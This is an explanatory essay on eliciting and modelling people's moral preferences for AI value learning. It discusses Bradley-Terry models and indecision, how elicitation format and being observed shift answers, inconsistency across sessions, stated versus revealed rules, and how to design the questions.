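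Suppose someone must choose whether a trolley spares their mother or 1,000 strangers. They give saving more people a weight of 0.5 and protecting family 0.4. The total evidence is 0.9, but the strangers lead by only 0.1. If the person needs a lead of at least a quarter of the total to decide, the result is conflict. Now suppose the choice is between two pieces of trash, where one minor priority gives 0.1 in favor of sparing the first and nothing favors the second. The lead is again 0.1, but the total is also only 0.1, and the person is indifferent. A Bradley-Terry model represents both cases with the same lead.

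Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which people never feel conflict or indifference and can judge each case without considering any other. They also simulate people who feel torn but have to answer anyway. Each of the 40 simulated people had a set of weights on five features, and a program that assumed Bradley-Terry tried to learn those weights. The table shows the value lost by following the learned rule, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

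| How people answer when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the weightiest priority that clearly favors one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The way of answering in the second row is lexicographic, and it made the program overrate the top priority in 38 of 40 runs, by an average of 0.13 when all the weights add up to 1. So a person who weighs values but falls back on the most important one in hard cases will look more like a strict ranker than they are. The average losses are small because most choices are easy, so a designer who checked only average performance would miss the large errors. However, the simulation defined the weights as what the simulated people truly wanted. If a real person's considered view is that the most important value should settle hard cases, the learned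 rule's error is smaller than the figures given here.

The learned weights were much more accurate when people could say that they were undecided. With moderately frequent indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though they chose exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, and 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers. Undecided answers help because they show that the evidence is either weak or nearly balanced. Whether people could distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference.

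These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking. The program also picked its own questions, and forced choices did better at the highest level of indecision. But indecision is common. Flanigan and Si found signs of it, such as going back and forth or hedging, in the transcripts of 18 of Keswani and colleagues' 20 kidney interviews.

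Some priorities do not show up in single comparisons at all. For example, someone dividing two goods between two recipients, one of them a relative, might care almost entirely about sharing equally. A question about the first good alone can't reveal this, because who should get it depends on who gets the second. If the person also slightly prefers family, they will choose the relative every time. Flanigan and Si show that the program then learns a rule that gives everything to the relative. To discover the wish for equal shares, someone has to ask about the whole policy.

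### How the question changes the answer

How researchers ask can also change the apparent exchange rate. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) offered 697 people in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation to treat tuberculosis patients in India, enough to save one life on average. Some got a single offer of €100. Others made the choice at each of 21 prices from €0 to €200, one of which a computer would draw at random. Choices were either anonymous or read aloud to a committee of three (the observed condition). The table shows how many gave up €100 to save a life.

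| | Anonymous | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Single offer | 59% | 63% |
| Price list | 48% | 72% |

The differences between the two methods fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but there is strong evidence that being observed matters more with a price list. Bénabou and colleagues propose that a list makes a good reputation cheap, since someone who refuses every price up to €200 looks incorruptible but gives up only €100 on average. In a follow-up experiment with vouchers for a university shop, where reputation should not matter, the two methods gave similar results.

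Even at the top price, 26 percent of anonymous participants refused, compared with 44 percent of observed ones. A program that learned from the observed group would therefore infer absolute rules far more often. Bénabou and colleagues treat the 26 percent as an upper limit on the share of people who would refuse any price, since some of them might accept €2,000. Because experimenters have limited budgets, offering higher prices can lower this limit but can never confirm that anyone would refuse every price.

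Answers to one kind of moral question may also be a poor guide to another. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, gave 593 people six tasks that set a rule against a good result. In four of them, participants had to break the rule to secure a €15 donation to children with cancer, for example by lying, paying a bribe or making a repugnant statement. The share who kept to the rule ranged from 20 percent for bribery to 44 percent for the repugnant statement.

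Hardly anyone followed the rule in five or six tasks, and only a tenth of participants never followed it. A participant's answer to a trolley problem with real lives at stake correlated weakly with lying (0.16) and hardly at all with the other choices. Generosity was much more consistent across a separate set of games. These results are evidence against a general type of person who always puts rules first, but they are compatible with strict ranking, because a person may rank honesty above the donation and the donation above a ban on bribes. A model trained on trolley problems will predict little about lies or bribes.

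In one study, about a quarter of participants refused to sacrifice one life for three, whether the lives were real or hypothetical, which suggests that surveys can reflect real choices. But hypothetical choices do not always match real ones so closely. Bénabou and colleagues describe experiments by Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger in which people became more willing to donate as the donation became less likely to take effect. Someone who ranked the duty to give strictly above its results would have given the same amount each time.

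### Judgments that change over time

People change their answers even when the question and format stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people compared kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. These figures include only people who passed every attention check, so a less careful group would probably be less consistent.

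Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, and sorted participants by how stable their answers and models were. A neural network trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people below the median on both measures than for the 147 above it on both. For the less stable group, errors generally increased with the number of questions since training.

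Participants with the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could make them look more like rankers in the last session than in the first. They may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what they thought. Anyone trying to learn their values should discount the later answers if they were tired, but prefer those answers if they had worked out their views. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone do not show which happened, so researchers also need to ask people why they changed.

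### When people profess a rule and then break it

Suppose someone says that nothing could justify a lie, but often tells small ones to spare people's feelings. A program that learns from this person's statements would learn an absolute rule against lying, while one that learns from their behavior would learn a modest penalty for lying that sparing someone's feelings can outweigh. Researchers disagree about whether statements or behavior are the better guide to a person's values.

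The case for learning values from behaviour is that stated principles can be unreliable. Students who called their integrity non-tradable took bribes as readily as others, and many people who say "no matter how great the benefits" have not thought of benefits larger than money. Bénabou and colleagues see the rise from 26 to 44 percent under observation as a reason to doubt public statements of principle. A learner that took such statements literally would also assign many people incompatible rule orderings, because they profess several absolute prohibitions.

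The case for learning from what people say they value is that they often fail to do what they believe is right. A man who lies out of embarrassment may not want an assistant to copy the habit and lie for him. An answer given in front of a committee is also not necessarily false. It may show how a person acts when they take their principles seriously, while an anonymous answer shows how they act when they are tempted. Keswani and colleagues argue that people would trust a system more if it followed the preference they consider ideal.

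Much of the dispute depends on what the model is for. Behaviour is better evidence than stated rules for predicting whether someone will accept a bribe, provided it comes from conditions like those in which the person will act. But it is not enough for deciding what a machine may do on someone's behalf, because it mixes the exceptions people would defend with the ones they regret. In Baron and Leshner's interviews, people kept most of their absolute rules when asked for counterexamples. Those rules deserve more weight than a few careless choices, though people give up nothing by stating a rule in an interview, and their answers cannot show what they would do under pressure.

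A reasonable policy is therefore to start from the professed rule, use behavior to find possible exceptions, and ask the person about each one. Someone might agree that white lies are fine but reject the inference that larger lies are fine for larger benefits. Flanigan and Si propose a similar method, in which people first state their priorities and a program then uses them to interpret their choices. When there is no time to ask, wrongly keeping a professed rule is often safer than wrongly breaking it, because someone can usually authorize the exception later. This doesn't hold when people could die because of the delay.

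### What to ask, and whom

The easiest improvement is to widen the range of benefits. Seven questions, with benefits of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million, can place a consistent person's exchange rate within a factor of ten. If the person refuses all seven trades, the result should be recorded as "more than a million", because any specific number would depend on the penalty the programmer chose. The questions should also include pairs of options that tie on the top rule, to distinguish people who rank rules strictly from people who care only about that rule.

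People may not believe that one lie could help a million strangers, so researchers who ask such extreme questions should also ask how likely people think the stated outcome is. A long series of questions with rising numbers may also lead people to think they are supposed to accept a trade at some point. Asking some people a single extreme question and others the whole series would show how much the format matters. Repeating a few questions would help estimate how often people answer by mistake, and an "I can't decide" option would keep people from inventing a preference.

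The designer should choose the model's features as carefully as its numbers. If the data do not record whether a harm is a means or a side effect, who causes it, or what setting it happens in, a person who follows a consistent rule can look inconsistent. The designer should choose these features in advance instead of adding one after every surprising answer. Because trolley choices are such weak evidence of how people judge lies and bribes, the questions should come from the situations in which the system will be used.

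A model of the average person may describe nobody in the group. In Keswani and colleagues' study, a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers predicted individuals less well than models trained on each person separately. Separate models can also represent one person as following a constraint and another as trading considerations off at some rate, and those of Cousins and colleagues allow for people simplifying each feature in their own way. But each person can answer only so many questions. A compromise is to sort people into a few types, such as those who refuse every trade, those who trade at a steady rate and those who ignore small differences, and use the remaining questions on cases where the types would answer differently.
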